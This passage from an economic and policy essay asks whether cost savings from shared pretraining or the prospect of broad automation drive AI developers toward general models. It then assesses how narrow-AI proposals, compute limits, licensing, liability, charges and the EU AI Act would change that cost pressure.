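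Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a related point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They said that booking flights and hotels takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time, though people think of it as the agent's job. Software that books flights therefore doesn't replace the agent and has little effect on the economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett later founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. In its launch statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company predicts that ordinary labor will provide "the lion's share of value from AI".

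### Many narrow systems could also do every task

The growth argument requires AI to cover nearly every task, but not with a single model. In the ten-hour example, ten narrow systems would remove the bottleneck as completely as one general system. Most of the automation that Jones and Tonetti describe came from narrow machines, such as combine harvesters and welding robots.

One good reason to doubt that narrow systems could fully automate work is that the tasks in a job depend on each other. Erdil told Patel that most work on a computer consists of simple steps, but that combining them is hard. If every narrow system needs a person to decide what it does next and check its output, that person becomes a bottleneck. Another system could do the coordinating, but it would have to understand a good deal about every task, which would make it fairly general itself.

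The other reason is that many tasks are too small to justify the cost of training their own model. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* divides the cost of automating a task into training a general model and customizing it. As in Barnett's trillion-dollar example, a small task may still be worth the cost of customization once the general model exists. If growth depends on automating thousands of such tasks, a general model may be the only affordable way to do it. This is a strong argument for generality, but it relies on economies of scope. Bottlenecks make the small tasks worth automating, but the reason to use one model for them is that they can share its training cost.

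The same point helps with a dispute about how fast the economy will grow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The post attributes most of the difference to beliefs about how general AI will be. If learning transfers between tasks, robots could do most human labor by around 2030, and the remaining weak links would be things like energy. On this view, generality causes economic growth, which could be true even if the companies building general models never think about growth.

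Firms have little reason to consider economic growth because they make decisions based on their own budgets. A hospital buys scheduling software to reduce its own expenses, without counting the effect on national output. Erdil and Barnett point out that firms have too little incentive to do research because much of the benefit goes to others, and the same is true of economic growth. Firms do capture some of the gain. As automated work becomes cheap, customers spend a larger share of their money on the remaining human tasks, so a company that automates one of them could earn a great deal. But it could do so with a narrow system, and competition would eventually pass much of the gain to customers.

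Conversable Economist notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no lasting acceleration from electricity or computing. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Firms still bought computers because the machines were useful in their own work. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over the coming decade. Similarly, a company could accept that estimate and still save money by using one model for 20 tasks.

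### Four cases

The worked example can show the two effects separately. Suppose ten of the company's 20 tasks are worth $300m each to automate and the other ten $100m each, for a total of $4,000m before costs. The example leaves out running costs.

With economies of scope, the general model costs $2,000m plus $10m per task, and each narrow model costs $150m, as before. Without them, a general model costs $150m per task, so it saves nothing on training and the company may as well choose narrow models, which are cheaper to run. With bottlenecks, the company earns nothing until it has automated all 20 tasks; otherwise, it earns money from each task separately.

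| | Economies of scope | No economies of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | One general model for 20 tasks, gaining $1,800m | 20 narrow models, gaining $1,000m |
| No bottlenecks | One general model for 20 tasks, gaining $1,800m | Ten narrow models, gaining $1,500m |

Economies of scope determine what kind of system the company builds, while bottlenecks affect how many tasks it automates. If there are bottlenecks but no economies of scope, the company automates everything with separate systems, much as Drexler imagined. It builds a general model when economies of scope make that cheaper, even if there are no bottlenecks.

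Bottlenecks can still switch the company's choice from narrow models to a general one when the less valuable tasks are worth very little. Suppose these tasks are worth $50m each instead of $100m. Without bottlenecks, the company gains $1,500m by building narrow models for the ten best tasks and only $1,300m by building a general model for all 20, so it chooses narrow models. With bottlenecks, it has to automate all 20 tasks or none. The general model still gains $1,300m, while 20 narrow models gain only $500m. Bottlenecks therefore favor the general model, but only because economies of scope make it cheaper to build than 20 narrow ones.

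This company owns all 20 tasks, so it receives the whole benefit of removing the bottleneck, as an employer automating a complete job realistically could. In the wider economy, the tasks belong to many firms, and each firm's gain may depend on what the others automate. A developer would have to collect enough from all of them to pay for the general model.

### Spending in advance of the market

The best objection to separating cost from growth is that sharing a fixed cost is worthless without enough customers to share it. A developer has to pay for pretraining before it knows how many tasks the model will serve. Investors may be willing to pay because they expect AI to automate most work. In an earlier version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) attribute the willingness to spend so much on pretraining to the wide range of tasks to which companies can then adapt the model.

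Early spending was out of proportion to early sales. The revised version of the paper puts the market for generative AI at $3bn in 2023. By November 2024, Microsoft alone had provided close to $14bn to OpenAI. Korinek and Vipra infer that companies were investing for much larger rewards later. They write that if AI could eventually perform any cognitive task and control suitable machines, its market would be the entire economy.

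However, a market can be wide without growing fast. According to a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, Mechanize describes its potential market as the wages employers already pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. A developer that captured 1% of the world's wages would earn $600 billion a year even if the economy never grew. The developer also would not need to automate nearly everything. The general model in the worked example becomes cheaper at 15 tasks, whether the economy has 20 tasks or 20,000.

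By 2026, sales to existing customers could pay for much of the work on general models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of the year and still held $131bn of the $141bn it had raised. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, or $67bn at an annual rate, while its compute commitments come to roughly $800bn over many years. Existing customers might therefore be enough to explain why Anthropic builds general models, but the size of its commitments suggests that it expects a much bigger market, with AI taking on much more work.

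### Motives besides cost and growth

Besides being more convenient than several separate products, a single assistant can keep track of a project as it moves from one kind of task to another. This could make a general product worth more to an employer that wants to automate a whole job.

The founders of the leading AI companies also wanted general AI before there was good evidence that it would be cheap. In 2015, OpenAI adopted the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity. That was about four years before language research turned to general base models, so economies of scope in pretraining can't explain the choice. But OpenAI's early projects included systems for a single task, such as playing the video game Dota 2. Its ambition stayed the same while its methods changed, which suggests that the ambition alone did not determine what it built.

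The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, regards the promise of AGI largely as a sales pitch to keep investors funding AI companies. It mentions a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100bn in profits. If the institute is right, the stated aim of building AGI is better evidence of what attracts investors than of what AI companies believe. The aim could still push companies toward generality, since a company that has raised money by promising AGI has to show progress toward it.

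Competition between developers adds to the pressure. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival took first place on LMSYS, a public ranking based on which of two models better answers a user's request. Users can ask about anything, so an excellent legal model with no other skills would do badly. When customers and investors watch rankings like this, a developer may add abilities that do not pay for themselves.

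Automating AI research is another motive, and perhaps the most important one for some companies. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this would produce runaway progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and adding more requires physical work throughout the economy.

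It is unclear how general a model would need to be for this purpose. Erdil and Barnett's example of a researcher who needs broad abilities is a medical scientist, who does much of the job in a laboratory, whereas AI researchers work mostly on computers. A company focused on automating their work might prefer a model that is exceptional at programming and designing experiments to one that is equally good at everything.

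### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about how developers and their customers would respond to changes in the market.

| Situation | If shared costs drive generality | If the prospect of broad automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Training narrow models becomes much cheaper | Developers train more narrow models from scratch | Developers still try to cover every task, with either kind of model |
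| Investors stop expecting AI to automate most work | Developers train smaller models but keep them general | Developers cut spending sharply and concentrate on the most profitable tasks |
| A firm needs AI for only one kind of work | It still starts from a general base model | No clear prediction |
| Developers decide which abilities to add | They add those that share data and training with existing ones | They add those that hold back whole jobs, even at high cost |

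The clearest evidence comes from firms that do one kind of work. Cursor and Harvey both built their products on general models, although neither needed a model that could automate the economy. Shared costs explain why such firms use general base models, but they are a weaker explanation for why developers built those models.

Developers tend to merge skills that rely on similar data and keep others in separate models, which also fits the cost explanation fairly well. If they only needed to cover every task, it would matter little whether the abilities were in one model or several.

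Public statements by the heads of AI companies give only limited support to Erdil and Barnett's version of the growth explanation. Their article responded to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all emphasized scientific research as the main source of AI's benefits. Altman came closest to the broader view by comparing AI to the transistor, which spread to every part of the economy, but he expected AI's effect on science to surpass everything else.

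Companies describe a much wider market when they want to raise money. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, reported in August that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. A market of that size would have to include a large part of the world's paid work. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus also gives a non-commercial motive. The company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

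The market estimate is weak evidence about why Anthropic builds general models. Investors want to know how much a company could eventually earn, so a developer would quote the largest defensible figure whether it had chosen a general model to save money or to automate the economy. The figure also doesn't show how many models would do the work. Better evidence would be what developers expected separate models to cost before they decided to train a general one, and how many tasks they thought the general model had to serve to be worth the money.

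## What the cost pressure does to narrow-AI strategies

Governments could give developers reasons to stop building general models, whether developers build them to save money or to automate the economy. The fifth premise of the cost argument is that firms follow cost and that public policy will not outweigh it. Some buyers pass up 90% discounts, which casts some doubt on the claim about firms. Whether policy could outweigh cost depends on the policy, and the writers who want to get AI's benefits from narrow or limited systems would forbid different things.

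### What the proposals would forbid

The most detailed proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He objects to systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and generality is the ability to do and learn tasks the system wasn't trained for. He counts intelligence as strong when a system matches human experts at what it does best. By these standards, AlphaFold is intelligent but not general, a self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor strongly intelligent.

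Aguirre's rules get stricter the more of these properties a system has. A company could train a system that is strong in only one without permission. It would have to register a system strong in two before training it, and would need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, before deploying it. A system strong in all three would need official approval before training began. Aguirre would also ban any model, narrow or general, that took more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to train. As of March 2025, no model had used that many.

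A general base model below this limit would be legal, and so would narrow products made from it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the web edition of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre expects developers with a limited computing budget to spend perhaps half of it on general pretraining and the rest on a narrower range of tasks. But all the computing behind a model would also count toward any model fine-tuned or distilled from it, so a company could not distill a forbidden model into a small legal one.

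The nonprofit ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while countries build the institutions to control it. The title refers to humanity's route to survival, not to narrow AI. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, lists four prohibitions: AI may not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve other AI systems, escape the environment its operators set, or be "unbounded". The last prohibition means that developers must be able to show in advance that an AI will stay within known limits.

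A system can be general without breaking any of these rules. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, ControlAI's director, gave AlphaFold as an example of a bounded system because it can only output protein structures. But he thought developers could bound general systems too, for instance by showing that a model had never been trained on chemistry. ControlAI would require one license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and another for each application built on it, with the developer declaring the application's purpose, so developers could still build narrow products on a general model.

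ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI could still cause trouble for narrow products. It applies to systems that developers train instead of writing by hand, and distillation uses one such system to train another. Miotti's clearest example of what the ban should prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably with GPT-5, so ControlAI probably doesn't mean to forbid a small translator. But he would leave borderline cases to the courts, and until they ruled, a company could not be sure that distillation, the cheapest way to make a narrow system, was legal.

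Karl von Wendt's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* goes furthest. He wants to stop developing AGI until someone solves alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue goals that agree with human values, and he suspects nobody can. He would rely on many specialized systems like AlphaFold, working with each other and with people. He would also forbid any set of narrow systems that together have both awareness of their strategic position and the ability to plan and act.

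Von Wendt's reasoning counts against general base models, though he does not discuss them. He trusts AlphaFold partly because it does not need a general model of the world that includes itself, and a contract-review tool distilled from a general language model might retain part of such a world model. A reader's comment on the essay compares AGI to stem cells, which can become any tissue but are especially likely to turn cancerous. The body keeps only about 200,000 of them among more than 30 trillion cells. The comparison better supports keeping a few general models and making specialized ones from them, because the body makes its specialized cells from stem cells.

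If von Wendt's plan excludes general base models, companies would lose the savings from shared pretraining. He accepts that many specialized systems may cost more to develop than one AGI, but thinks they could still produce a far better world than today's. Aguirre's and ControlAI's plans would let companies keep most of these savings, up to a limit. All three plans would also give up any growth that depends on the forbidden systems, though Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little".

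### How cheaper general systems undermine the rules

Suppose two suppliers compete for one task in the worked example, and each expects 20 billion calls. One has already trained the general model, so it only has to recover $10m for adaptation and $60m for running costs, and it breaks even at $3.50 per thousand calls. The other has to train a narrow model from scratch and recover $170m, so it breaks even at $8.50. A country that allowed only narrow models would have to block the cheaper foreign service or let its own suppliers lose customers.

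However, the supplier that has already paid its upfront costs has the advantage. If the narrow supplier trained its model first, each thousand calls costs it only $1, and the general supplier cannot profitably enter the market at less than $3.50.

Rules also lose support as they become more expensive to obey. At 20 billion calls per task, a ban on the general model costs the company nothing if it comes before training, because the general and narrow options both cost $3,400m. If developers then cut the cost of running a general model to $1 per thousand calls, the same as a narrow one, the general option would cost $2,600m and the ban would cost the company $800m. Miotti expects competition to weaken international agreements too, as countries that limit their own AI see others rush ahead and ask, "Why am I limiting myself?"

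Even sympathetic readers may object to how much these strategies give up. One reader of *A Narrow Path* wanted a version with a lower "safety tax", and thought the ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. Another objected that the ban would cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

A company can also broaden a restricted general model again with a little fine-tuning. A firm that sells a mortgage assistant built on a general model could add tax advice next year at little expense, and competition gives it a reason to. ControlAI worries that a company could build a dangerous general model and then seek approval for only one narrow use. It proposes requiring a license for each application, which would limit what the company may sell but leave the model's other abilities in place.

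Aguirre's definitions account for modification unevenly. A model escapes strict liability as a "passive" system only if it would remain largely unable to act by itself even after modest modification, but to escape as a "narrow" system it only needs a fixed, limited set of tasks that its developers designed and trained it for. Yet his risk tiers treat a significant ability to learn new tasks as a sign of generality, and fine-tuned base models often have that ability. Regulators would need to decide whether the narrow exemption depends on what the product does now or on what a customer could cheaply turn it into.

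### The charge or subsidy that would restore equality

Because of the incumbency effect, a policy that favors narrow models has to be stronger once a company has built a general one. Before the company in the worked example has built anything, its two options cost the same at 20 billion calls per task, so even a tiny charge on general models would tip the choice toward narrow ones. Once it has paid for the general model, using it costs another $70m per task, against $170m for a new narrow model, so the charge would have to exceed $100m per task.

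A government could make the two equal again by charging $5 per thousand calls to the general model, which adds $100m over 20 billion calls, or by contributing $100m to each narrow model. For 20 tasks, the subsidy comes to $2,000m, the same amount the company spent on training the general model.

The amounts depend on how heavily companies use each task:

| Calls per task | Charge per thousand calls before the general model exists | Charge per thousand calls afterwards | Subsidy per narrow model afterwards |
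|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | $6 | $26 | $130m |
| 10 billion | $2 | $12 | $120m |
| 20 billion | None | $5 | $100m |
| 40 billion | None | $1.50 | $60m |
| 70 billion | None | None | None |

A flat charge of $5 would therefore move only the tasks with more than 20 billion calls off the general model. The rest would stay on it and cost more.

A subsidy can have a more lasting effect than a charge. Once a company has trained a narrow model, running it for another 20 billion calls costs $20m, while adapting and running the general model would cost $70m, so the company has no reason to switch back when the subsidy ends. A charge must stay in place at least until companies have trained their narrow models. Companies that expect a later government to repeal it may prefer to pay it for a while and keep using the general model.

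These figures assume that companies train narrow models from scratch. If distillation costs $15m, as in the earlier version of the example, a distilled model costs $35m for 20 billion calls, half as much as using the general model directly. A government that objects only to general products may not need a charge. One that objects to the general base would also have to charge for calls to distilled models, at $6.75 per thousand, because training from scratch costs $135m more per task than distilling. If it acted before anybody had trained the general model, $1.75 per thousand would be enough.

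Limiting models early does much less harm to companies and their customers, but it means restricting a model before anyone knows how useful or dangerous it will be. No model exceeded Aguirre's limit in March 2025, so it took nothing away from existing products. If the same limit were imposed after companies had built and sold larger models, it would destroy their investments and the services their customers relied on.

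A government that acts late may get another chance when developers replace their models. If the next generation needs new pretraining, that cost is not yet sunk, so a charge announced in advance can affect whether they build it. Long-term contracts for chips make this chance smaller than the worked example suggests, because developers have to pay for the chips whatever they train.

### Reasons the pressure may be manageable

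Some narrow systems, such as the specialized models that predict protein structures, already outcompete general-purpose models without protection. Aguirre points out that AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much computing as GPT-4. He also observes that the cost of running large models is already pushing companies toward smaller, specialized models distilled from them. But he warns that some tasks are less narrow than they look. A self-driving car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road.

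The concentration of base models in a few companies can also help a regulator. Large training runs need specialized chips, and Aguirre notes that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats this supply chain as a significant source of leverage, though it is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreements.

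If companies instead trained thousands of small narrow models, regulators would lose much of this leverage, and some of the models could still be dangerous. Aguirre would place an expert virology system in a higher risk tier even if it was narrow and passive. For someone mainly concerned with effective oversight, many narrow products built on a few closely supervised base models might be better than thousands of separate narrow models. This advantage disappears once a developer releases its base model for download, since nobody can supervise or recall every copy. Aguirre would therefore assume that users will remove any safeguards they can.

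If a general model creates risks for people who neither make nor buy it, its low price leaves out the expected harm to them. Adding a charge equal to that harm would correct the comparison between general and narrow systems. Whether $5 per thousand calls is too high or too low then depends on how much harm the general model is likely to do, which is far harder to estimate than its running cost.

### Limits, licenses and liability

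A limit on training compute applies before a developer has spent the money on training, and compliance is easier to verify than with a rule based on a definition of intelligence. The limit doesn't directly distinguish between general and narrow models, so a developer could still build a general model just below it. Aguirre hopes that limits would make it more practical to assemble capable systems from parts that people can inspect, since developers could no longer rely on ever larger training runs.

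A fixed limit on training computation would become less effective as methods improved. Aguirre cites research finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If training efficiency for leading models improved at that rate, after five years a run of about 10^25 FLOP would match what originally took 10^27. Regulators would have to lower the limit about a hundredfold to hold the permitted level of ability constant, and would then have to watch many more companies. Aguirre acknowledges that limits on computation may not work for long.

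Licensing based on what a model can do can unintentionally favor generality. Suppose a license for the general model costs $200m in tests and paperwork. Over 20 tasks, this comes to $10m each, or 50 cents per thousand calls at 20 billion calls per task. If each task instead had a narrow model that needed its own $20m license, the narrow suppliers would pay twice as much in total. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes automatic approval for applications that add no significant capability. This would spare small firms much of the paperwork, but it would also make a licensed general base an even cheaper starting point.

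A licensing agency also needs reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework from OpenAI and finds that it describes how federal rules would override state ones in far more detail than how models would be measured, what thresholds would apply or which institutions would assess them. Eight days after OpenAI published the framework, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Such a regime would need the same methods, thresholds and institutions before regulators could use it to distinguish a narrow system from a general model with a restrictive prompt.

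Regulators could also supervise companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, whatever their models or uses. Such laws could cover a firm that sells only a translator but keeps a powerful general model on its own computers. But if the same rules applied either way, the firm would have little regulatory incentive to train narrow models instead.

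Liability rules can directly favor narrow systems. Aguirre proposes strict liability for highly general, capable and autonomous systems, which means a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so each company responsible for the system could have to pay for all of the harm. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for ordinary, fault-based liability instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* similarly recommends strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and would keep systems for one field under that field's existing standards.

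In the worked example, the 20 tasks receive 400 billion calls. For liability to have the same effect as a charge of $5 per thousand calls, the developer would have to expect to pay $2bn in damages, which corresponds to a 2% chance of causing $100bn of harm. But a developer worth $20bn can lose only $20bn, so its expected payment is $400m, or $1 per thousand calls. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Aguirre would add personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, but he still thinks liability should not be the main tool for preventing large-scale harm.

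### Charges and public funding

A charge on use avoids the problem of bankruptcy because developers pay it whether or not an accident happens. But it requires a count of calls, and companies that run downloaded models on their own computers have no reason to report theirs. Aguirre describes chips that would need new permission after a set amount of computing, which could be used to measure use. His method of accounting for distillation could also help, because it would identify small models that got their abilities from a much larger one.

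Governments can more easily impose a charge where a model is sold than where it is trained. Aguirre accepts that companies can usually avoid a local ban on development by moving elsewhere. A charge on sales would apply equally to foreign and domestic suppliers of general models, which would limit the undercutting that narrow suppliers face when only one country has a ban.

Publicly funding narrow AI doesn't require policing general models, but it leaves companies free to build them. Aguirre recommends a national program to invest in AI for science and another to prove mathematically that a system has features such as a working off switch. Any narrow scientific tools that came out of such a program could remain in use long after the grants ended. But the government would have to choose which tasks to fund, and a few bad choices could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Grants for narrow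 products would also do little to discourage general pretraining if recipients distilled an existing model, so the government would have to state in the grant terms whether distillation is allowed.

### What European law rewards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives narrow models a modest advantage. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for use in many other systems. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says such models matter so much to innovation because they are this versatile.

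artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters can reach that figure, so the test covers far more than the leading systems. But a model for a specialized purpose such as transcription, weather forecasting or games is exempt if it lacks broad abilities. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a transcription model, which generates text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP but is not general-purpose because it does little else competently.

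The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, summarize their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office was not due to have full enforcement powers until August 2026. The Commission's guidelines on these duties are not binding, according to its *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

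The exemption depends on the model, so building a narrow product on a general model does not exempt that model, and its developer keeps its duties. A company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Cursor's unusually heavy additional training for Composer 2.5 would easily exceed that threshold, and Cursor's status would then depend on whether a coding model still counts as general-purpose.

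Other parts of the Act regulate AI by its use, so a narrow program that ranks job applicants can face stricter rules than a general chatbot. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists draft guidance from May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. The Act lets some systems in sensitive fields avoid that classification if they perform only a "narrow procedural task", which favors narrow deployed systems regardless of the underlying model.

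The Act's rules for general-purpose models are unlikely to change many decisions on cost alone. If they cost the developer in the worked example $50m, that would be $2.5m for each of the 20 tasks, or about 13 cents per thousand calls at 20 billion calls per task. The added cost would have to reach $5 per thousand calls to make a new narrow model worth training.
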